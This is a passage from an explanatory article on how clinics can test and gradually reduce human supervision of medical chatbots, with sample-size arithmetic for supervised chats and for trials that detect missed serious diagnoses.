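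A team should set these limits before each step. Suppose it decides that a chatbot may work without live supervision only if fewer than 1% of chats need a correction that affects the patient's care. Even if no chat needed such a correction, the team would need about 300 supervised chats to show that the chatbot met this limit. The 100 chats in Boston could not have been enough, and at least one or two of the supervisors' remarks there might have counted as such corrections.

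Clinics can also reduce supervision gradually. Brodeur and colleagues mention Mo, a chatbot from the company Alan Health, whose replies must each be rated by a physician within 15 minutes. A clinic could move from live watching to this kind of quick review, and then to checking a random sample. At each stage, it should check how many of the serious errors found by a full review are also found by the lighter check of the same chats. If the model changes, as it did halfway through the Boston study, the new version should be tested again with AI patients and a small set of actors before more patients use it.

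The final trial must be large to detect harm. If usual care misses a serious diagnosis in 2% of patients, a trial needs about 1,140 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that a chatbot has doubled this rate. The two groups together would be slightly larger than the whole PreA trial. If usual care misses a serious diagnosis in only 0.2% of patients, detecting a doubling takes about 11,700 patients per group. Few trials will be that big, so a clinic that adopts a chatbot after a successful trial should keep checking its patients' records for missed emergencies.
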